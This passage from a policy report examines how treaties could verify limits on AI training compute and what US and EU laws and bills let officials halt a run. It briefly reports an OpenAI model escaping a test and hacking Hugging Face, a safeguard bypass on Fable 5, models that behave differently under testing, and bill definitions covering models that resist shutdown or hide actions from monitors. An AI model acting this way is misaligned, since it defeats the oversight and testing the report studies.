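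| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | Too few chips for the run | 154 |

Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, even a worldwide search for runs of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 570 inspectors. For runs of 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimated about 232, assuming faster chips and monthly rounds of inspection. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, so a shortage of inspectors is unlikely to defeat the scheme.

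The formula makes more demanding assumptions about the chips: that the register is complete, that the owner cannot influence which chips the inspectors choose, and that every chip in the run carries evidence of it. Random snapshots weaken the last assumption only slightly. If a chip stores one every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of storing at least one during 30 days of training, which lowers the chance that 300 inspections detect the run from 95 to 94 percent. Missing evidence is a much bigger problem. If an owner could remove the evidence from nine chips in ten, detecting the run would take ten times as many inspections, and chips without the necessary security features would never store any evidence. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without those features.

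### Forged records

The inspectors also have to recognise a forged transcript, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. Shavit adapted the re-running test from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method that lets a developer show it trained a model that someone else claims to own. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original test. Shavit's inspectors would face a stronger opponent, since the developer knows how the real run went and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the run itself.

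Some rules would make forgery harder. A developer could try to report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated by a known procedure, so that inspectors can confirm the starting point. The rules could also require the developer to store a hash of its data and settings before training starts. Because no snapshots of the run would exist yet, the developer could not invent data to match one.

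It is unclear how that second rule could work for reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, because the data depend on what the model does as it trains.

Later work has not solved the forgery problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists detecting forged code and data among the main open research problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates all methods of this kind as needing research and development.

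Shavit's scheme would also make training more expensive for developers, even if it worked. Chips would pause briefly for each snapshot, a single checkpoint can take up terabytes of storage, and someone has to pay for the trusted cluster. Shavit does not measure the total cost, but says developers would accept a 1 percent increase in training costs much more easily than a 20 percent increase.

### Measuring a chip's electricity use

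Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that one layer might catch a cheat who gets past another. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one kind to record the data moving between chips and the other to measure physical quantities such as electric current. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

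The most recent experimental results come from measuring electric current, and they bear directly on Koonin's comparison with weather forecasting. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other tasks. A program trained on some of the recordings could distinguish training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models not in those recordings.

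The method works because training, unlike answering questions, includes a step in which the chip updates the model's weights after calculating how each should change. This step moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic, so the current dips briefly, and the program can detect the pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried disguising training as question-answering. This slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent, and an improved detector still caught nearly all of the disguised training.

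Koonin may still be right about what someone outside the building can tell. The probe has to be on the chip's cable and belong to the inspector, because the chip owner's software could falsify the chip's internal readings.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of chip and probe but needed no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the current during permitted work and had a program flag any current that looked different. He then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary question-answering. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

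One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at a similar rate, a data centre with 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters. Llama 3.1-405B is about 2,400 times as large.

Kimpson found a more serious weakness in how inspectors record permitted work. If they leave out a permitted task by mistake, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and they notice. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without alerting them. Inspectors would have to be certain what the chip was doing during the recording, which probably means seeing the code at least once. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see the code might have to live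 on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country.

Sensors also create a risk for the chip's owner. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical measurements of this kind to work out a model's design and even its weights. Baker and colleagues would therefore have both sides examine every sensor design, and would limit how much data a sensor can send out.

### Accounting for every hour

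Inspectors only need to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run, so they do not have to identify everything a data centre does. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting.

Checking is much harder when the limit on training compute is low. A site with 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors accounted for 90 percent of its chip time, the rest would be enough for only 10^25 FLOP, well below a cap of 10^26. To enforce a cap of 10^24, they would have to account for 99 percent. If a company had ten such sites, it could combine the unexplained time at all of them, so inspectors would have to account for 99.9 percent at each.

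Measurements from outside the chip are unlikely to be that precise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors must allow for this repetition to avoid accusing honest developers, but a dishonest developer could hide other work within the allowance. Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Fewer rules will be able to tolerate it as algorithms improve.

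### Recording what enters and leaves

Baker and colleagues would also use network taps, which record data as it moves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world, because recording everything that passes between individual chips would require redesigning some of the centre's most advanced hardware.

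Their device would compute a hash of everything that passes through it and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner stored the original data. The inspector could later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the originals in a secure facility and show that its declared work would have generated them. By the same sampling formula, if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

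Much of the design deals with mistrust between the owner and the inspector, and neither has to trust a processor that the other built. The outgoing signal passes through an optical splitter, a passive component that gives the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives. The device also rewrites details such as the timing of messages, which someone could use to send hidden information.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. An owner could still train a forbidden model, but the device would make it hard to get the results out of the building unnoticed. It would rely on guards and cameras to make sure nobody adds a cable or carries out a hard drive. The owner would have to keep all the original data for as long as the agreement required.

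### Limiting communication between chips

Another approach is to make the hardware unsuitable for large training runs, so that inspectors need to know less about what it is doing. In a large run, groups of chips constantly exchange corrections to billions of weights, while a model that answers questions only needs to take in and send out text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between them.

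They used Llama 3.1-405B to compare how much communication training and answering questions need. One set of corrections takes up about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of 405 billion weights. Llama's chips finished a training step about every 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. A pod answering questions might read 40,000 tokens per second, at about two bytes each, or 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication.

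The methods developers use to train across several sites narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange corrections 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100, so training would need only 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would leave enough bandwidth for text but make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

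*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) casts doubt on whether such limits would last, citing Google DeepMind research in which models were trained with about a hundredth of the usual communication. Scher and Thiergart's calculation already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, so that result alone does not defeat their proposal, though a further hundredfold improvement would.

The limit might also miss training that needs little communication. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that uses most of its computing power to generate artificial training data, a task that resembles answering questions. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, since much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at tasks. Limits on communication between pods might therefore work well against pretraining but leave much of the later training possible.

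The main advantage of this method is that it protects secrets. Inspectors would check cables and switches and watch them with cameras, without needing to see any code. But owners would lose some performance. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so a switch would have to open a fast connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might not run at all. Each pod might also need a metal cage that blocks signals, to stop anyone from connecting pods by hidden radio.

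### Guards built into the hardware

Security features inside AI chips would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips are doing, and some already exist. Nvidia and other chip designers offer Confidential Computing, which lets several parties combine secret data on a chip that will run only a program they have all approved. The chip then signs the result to show that it came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot to test AI models without exposing them.

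Such features have a poor security record. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

James Petrie and others have proposed a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a separate secure processor would share a sealed case with the AI chip. In some versions, forcing the case open would destroy the chip. The processor could count the chip's operations, record hashes of the training data and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If the case were tamper-proof, inspectors would not need to know where the chip was.

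Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But both rival states would have to be convinced that the processor contained no hidden functions, and a mistake could disable expensive hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this approach, like re-running, as still requiring research and development.

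### Runs divided among cloud providers

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which know who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long. That is enough information for a provider to report a single large job. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of reporting on compute use, but only two would require providers to check who their customers are.

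A customer could avoid a simple reporting rule by splitting a run of 10^26 FLOP into ten jobs of 10^25 at ten providers, each of which would see only a customer well below a 10^26 threshold. If the providers reported smaller jobs to a central office, the office could add them up, but it would first have to discover that ten customers with different names belonged to the same company. It would then have to tell ten parts of one run from ten unrelated projects. Heavy data traffic between the sites would suggest a single run, but bills and chip counts alone would not be enough to tell.

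Shavit's system handles some of these cases. If the jobs run one after another, each starting from the last one's weights, the transcripts would show the connection. If they run at the same time, inspectors could treat all owners as one and sample from all the world's chips, though this would take far more resources, as the last column of the table shows. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the reporting threshold below the real limit, for example at half of it, to catch runs that someone has split up. This would help catch a run split into two parts, but not one split into ten.

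They also expect a cloud provider to notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an international inspector would. If a provider failed to report a violation when it had a duty to, inspectors could take this as a sign that it was involved. But customers would lose privacy, even though most of them have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### How soon these methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long various methods would take to develop. The table lists their estimates, the current state of the work, and the main costs.

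| Method | Present state | Estimated time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of a run | No reliable test for forged records | 1 to 5 years | Trusted cluster, storage, access to code inside the cluster |
| Comparing current with a recording | Tested on one chip | Under 2 years | Inspectors may see code briefly |
| Communication limits | Adaptable from existing equipment | Under 1 or under 2 years, in different parts of their report | Slow loading, limits on images and video |
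| FlexHEG | Early design | 2 to 5 years | New hardware that both sides must trust |
| Chips that can only run finished models | Some specialised chips exist, but owners could adapt several for training | 1 to 4 years | Less flexible hardware |
| Switching chips off | Possible now | Under 1 year | Loss of all use |

These figures assume that governments are strongly committed to an agreement. Without that commitment, progress has been slow. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a method of comparing electrical current with a recording would take less than two years to develop. Two years later, Kimpson could find no earlier experiment that had tried it with an external sensor.

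Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that small data centres will be able to train large models together and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. States would have to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build at least one data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run. They thought of a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they warn that cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

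Inspectors could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers much sooner. Many people work on large models. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. But a determined government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and this would be easier if AI systems did more of the engineering.

### Switching chips off

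If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort. Inspectors would watch continuously to make sure the chips stayed off and, if doubts remained, the owner would shut down the whole site. This option is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring known data centres a solvable problem.

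A shutdown is much easier to verify than a training run. Inspectors can measure the electricity entering the site, check its backup generators and perhaps use thermal cameras, without learning anything about the code. Scher and Thiergart warn that cutting power to a whole building would also stop any other important computers inside, so they recommend keeping AI chips separate.

At $2 per chip-hour, an owner who switches off 29,000 H100s loses about $1.4 million a day in rent, and customers lose the services running on them. A government could use these losses to encourage cooperation by requiring owners who refuse sensors and records to leave their chips off, while letting those who accept them keep their permitted work running.

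## Giving a regulator the power to stop a training run

If inspectors find a forbidden training run, an official still needs the legal power to stop it. Neither the European Union nor the United States has clearly given anyone that power over a run that has not yet produced a model. Their laws deal mostly with models that companies have released or are about to release. At least two bills in the US Congress would let the government halt development itself.

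### What officials can do now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the power to stop a training run. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. The company must also test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

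Apart from the demand for documents, these powers apply only when there is a model that someone can test or sell. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify early. The Commission could warn a company halfway through a run that it expects to keep the finished model out of Europe. The company might stop, but it could also finish the run and sell the model elsewhere or use it in its own research.

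California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. No state official can order a company to stop training or hold back a model. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models the developer uses only internally. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's rent for the chips in a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

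New York's RAISE Act is similar. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Koonin lists it among the laws that took effect in 2026. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that ban in amendments they agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul.

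The federal government has instead asked companies to cooperate. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invited them to submit models for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to give officials access up to 30 days before wider release, according to a page from the Office of Rep. Lieu. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. It replaced a more ambitious draft that the president withdrew, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

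Later that month, the Commerce Department nevertheless put export controls on two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls before the end of June.

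Export controls might also apply to training. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. A control on an unfinished model could therefore keep much of a company's staff from working on it. But the company could give the work to citizens and permanent residents, and a court might object to officials using a trade law this way.

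By December the administration was asking for much more than it had in the June order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe its current approach as effectively requiring approval before release. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The June order contains no licensing power to enforce such demands, so a company that refused could at least argue in court that it had broken no law.

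### Bills that would block finished models

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would give officials firmer powers. Most of these bills concern release or use.

The oldest is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to hand over detailed information about a model's training and design. Nobody could deploy an advanced model without complying, and the bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, "deploy" includes releasing an open-source system, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

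Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began negotiating another bill in 2026. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

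Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let officials block a model only after showing a judge that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require companies to keep a working means of shutting down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down entirely, but only after determining that an incident had occurred. Incidents would include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The bill does not mention halting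 training, and it covers only companies that already sell access to a large model and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that incident, because it excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI said this one occurred during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. The government could argue that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a test.

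### Bills that would halt development

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House in July with four cosponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two committees.

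The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. To extend the suspension, the secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Together, the two orders could stop a run for 135 days before any renewal. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

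An order would still apply if the company renamed the model. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover any version made by further training and any later model trained largely on the original's outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for ten years.

But under the definitions in the July text, the secretary could not stop a training run until it had used more than 10^26 FLOP, because a "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than that amount. At a steady speed, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would pass the threshold on the tenth day, and one of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on about the 83rd. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would never have passed it. The model must also have been made available or used in commerce, and a company's lawyers could argue that an unfinished model has been neither. The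 drafters probably meant to cover runs in progress, because their definition of a developer includes a company that has only "initiated" training. Congress could close the gap by covering any run that the developer expects to pass the threshold.

The bill would also let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms will probably make a lower one necessary.

Even with better definitions, it would be hard to establish that a model nobody has used poses an imminent risk. The finding would probably rest on tests of a partly trained version, or on something the model had already done. The power would therefore work much better for stopping a run that had visibly gone wrong than for limiting the size of runs in general. The July text would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent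 catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised measures like those of June, but if the definitions turned out too narrow, officials would have no other way to restrict a model on those grounds.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. In the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Schiff's would require a licence before release. None would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done so, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets.

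Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most severe proposal on 23 September. Their bill would immediately halt work on any system trained with at least 10^25 FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, and people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary the sponsors published earlier that month, compares the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and includes a "corporate death penalty".

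A regulator could apply the pause before a model exists, because the pause depends on a count of operations. The ban is harder to apply, because a company may not know whether its model is covered until it has trained and tested it. The ban covers any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The condition for ending the pause also gives a lot of power to whoever controls the budget. Congress could prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, and a president who opposed it could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules. The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

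| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What officials could stop | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Deploying a model above 10^26 FLOP without joining the test programme | Department of Energy | Deployment | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |
| Senate draft | Government judges a model unsafe | Under negotiation | Release | No text published | Talks stalled in September |
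| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred | Department of Homeland Security | Use of the model | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Introduced July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Release or use | – | Leaked October, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Development, release and internal use | Up to $10 million a day, ten years in prison | Introduced July 2026, since revised |
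| Sanders–Casar | A run of 10^25 FLOP, or superintelligence | New department | Development and release | Up to 20 years in prison | Introduced September 2026 |

### Approving models as regulators approve drugs

An emergency order puts the burden of proof on the government, while a licensing system like the one for drugs puts it on the company, which has to wait when nobody knows whether its product is safe. The difference matters a great deal for AI because the evidence about a new model's dangers is often poor.

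To get permission to test a new drug on people, a company gives the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and animal results and a trial plan, then waits 30 days. Trials start with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands as evidence of safety accumulates. The agency decides whether the company may sell the drug only after these trials.

However, a chemist does not need the drug agency's approval to make a new molecule. If training a model is like making the molecule, rules copied from drug regulation would apply too late to stop a training run. They might still cover the company's own use of the model, since an unreleased model with access to internal computers can already do damage, as a drug can in its first trial.

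To control training itself, a regulator would have to approve a run in stages. The company might train to an agreed point, test the partly trained model, and ask permission to continue. Scaling laws would help predict the model's loss at the next stage but would be little help in predicting any specific ability. Two 30-day reviews during a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $830 million in chip rent if 290,000 H100s stood idle at $2 an hour each. The company would avoid most of this cost if it could move the chips to other work during each review.

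The tests are a bigger problem. Suppose a model takes some catastrophic action in a fraction p of the situations it meets. As with random inspections of chips, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3/n,

so testers who run 100,000 tests and see nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident only that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 3 cases in 100,000. If people used the model a billion times a day, that rate would still allow 30,000 catastrophic actions every day. Testers can do better by searching for the situations most likely to cause trouble, but then the formula no longer applies, and their confidence depends on how well they searched. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and some models can tell the difference.

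Drug trials have the same statistical problem, and rare side effects often appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. Regulators accept this because a drug usually harms only the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Carpenter and Ezell think drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly because AI's harms may spread well beyond the user, nobody can put reliable odds on some of them, and even the product is hard to define. They expect better testing methods to reduce some of these difficulties. Koonin is more pessimistic and thinks a required safety test before release would probably not work, because models have so many uses and change so quickly.

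### Supervising developers as examiners supervise banks

Koonin prefers a proposal in *The Wall Street Journal* that officials supervise AI companies as examiners supervise banks. Government examiners work with the largest American banks all year. They don't approve individual loans, but they read internal records, give each bank a confidential rating, and can order it to fix a problem or end a practice.

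This arrangement suits training better than a single test before release. An examiner inside an AI company could see the plan for a run before it started, follow the results as they came in, and learn that staff were worried about a model months before an outside tester could try it. The examiner could also see the small experiments and internal use of models that a compute threshold misses. Koonin would have companies keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents that a government body could read in confidence. He values supervisors' ability to demand fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, but he would not give them a veto over releases.

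Examiners without the power to stop anything depend on the company's willingness to listen, and even supervisors who have that power may use it too late. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had found many of the weaknesses but not forced the bank to correct them. Koonin warns of another failure, in which companies produce large amounts of paperwork that satisfies the rules but makes nobody safer.

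Congress could combine examiners with the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act. The examiners would supply the evidence that the secretary of commerce needs for a finding of imminent risk. Without them, that evidence would have to come from the company itself, a whistleblower or a visible accident.

### Staff, money and independence

If ten companies worked at the frontier and each had 30 resident examiners, the agency would need only 300, roughly the size of the IAEA's inspectorate. Finding 300 people who understand frontier training would be harder, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares that an examiner would have to give up. But the UK AI Security Institute has recruited such people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind.

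The agency would also need enough computing power of its own to test models thoroughly. It could fund this by charging companies fees, which is how the Food and Drug Administration raises nearly half of its budget.

Some of the bills give officials little time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to decide which companies and models it covers. Officials missed their deadline for the gain-of-function policy by more than ten months, even though they had funded that field for decades.

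The FRONTIER Act would need fewer government staff because it would license private "independent verification organizations" to do most of the checking. The largest developers would each have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this approach, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a statute could, and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

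But the developer would choose the verifier and pay it. Credit-rating agencies worked under the same arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and yearly reports to Congress on whether verifiers are independent. It would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to do the work, but it would remove one reason to do it carefully.

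Industry can also capture a regulator without paying it, by knowing more than the regulator does. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software. An AI regulator would start out even more dependent on the companies it regulates, because they run most of the tests and hold nearly all the data. They are also helping to write the law, as Anthropic's draft shows. But companies do not all want the same rules, and each has good reason to point out a provision that favours a rival.

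### Whether the companies would leave

Koonin objects to bank-style supervision mainly because AI companies could escape it. A bank cannot easily do so because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source", that is, move abroad, spread its work among several places, or publish its models.

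However, AI companies depend on things that governments control, most importantly chips. A company that left the United States would need to replace its American data centres. The 29,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each, not counting the building and the power supply. If the company also moved its headquarters, it would lose the export-licence exemption that American-owned data centres abroad can get. It could rent chips abroad instead of buying them, but the largest foreign sites often belong to American cloud companies, which the US government can also regulate.

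Moving would not necessarily put a company beyond the law either. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, and Congress could pass a similar rule for the American market. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind a company's affiliates and successors, as well as anyone who knowingly helped them break it, so a company could not escape it by handing the project to a foreign subsidiary. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance long claimed to have no headquarters, but American prosecutors obtained a guilty plea and more than $4 billion from it in 2023 because it had served American customers. That case took years, however, which would be far too long to stop a training run.

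A company is more likely to leave if a rule costs it more. At $2 per chip-hour, a 45-day suspension of a run on 29,000 H100s would waste about $63 million in rent, far less than the price of new chips. Falling behind competitors would be a bigger loss. That loss is hard to price, but it would be small if the delay were short and affected everyone. Under a permanent cap, however, a company that expected to earn tens of billions from larger models could afford to rebuild elsewhere if some country with enough electricity and chips would host it. Koonin's own proposal relies on this difference between small and large costs, since companies could also leave to avoid his record-keeping duties, and he evidently expects them to stay.

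Publishing a model is much easier than moving. An executive or an angry employee could irreversibly release the weights in an afternoon. A company would rarely do this as a business decision, because it would be giving away its main product. It might threaten to, but the bills that treat open release as a form of deployment would make the release a serious offence, as far as free-speech law allows. If the regulator stopped a run early, the company could publish only the partly trained model and its earlier ones, not the model that the regulator was worried about.

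The objection is strongest against a rule that only one country adopts. Koonin points out that an American supervisor has no authority over developers elsewhere who use published methods and chips they can buy or rent. Even if a suspended American company did not move abroad, foreign competitors could continue their own runs.

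## Restricting AI research itself

Even if a government stopped every large training run, researchers could still make smaller runs more effective. They could test new methods on a few chips and publish the ones that worked. Because better methods keep lowering the computation needed for a given capability, a fixed cap would eventually allow the models it was meant to prevent. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty calls limits on large runs a solid start, but also proposes restricting some research.

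### Why a cap on training may not be enough

The full text of the draft is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They mainly worry that steady progress would eventually let people train dangerous models on home computers, which they don't want governments to monitor. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. A similar discovery, or an approach outside today's methods that needs far fewer chips, could make a cap ineffective with little warning.

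A cap might slow research by itself if new methods took a lot of computation to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks at 36 methods used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a limit of around 10^21 FLOP, the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Eight H100s can do that much computation in less than four days. One H100 could run all the experiments in the transformer paper in little more than a day.

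These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies have kept secret. Among methods that needed a significant amount of computation to develop, the amount also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and a low cap would start to obstruct research.

MIRI's draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and eight would have been enough for half of Barnett's methods. In about 18 days, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft requires approval for a training run. The draft therefore relies on legal prohibitions, and on finding people who break them, to control research on small clusters.

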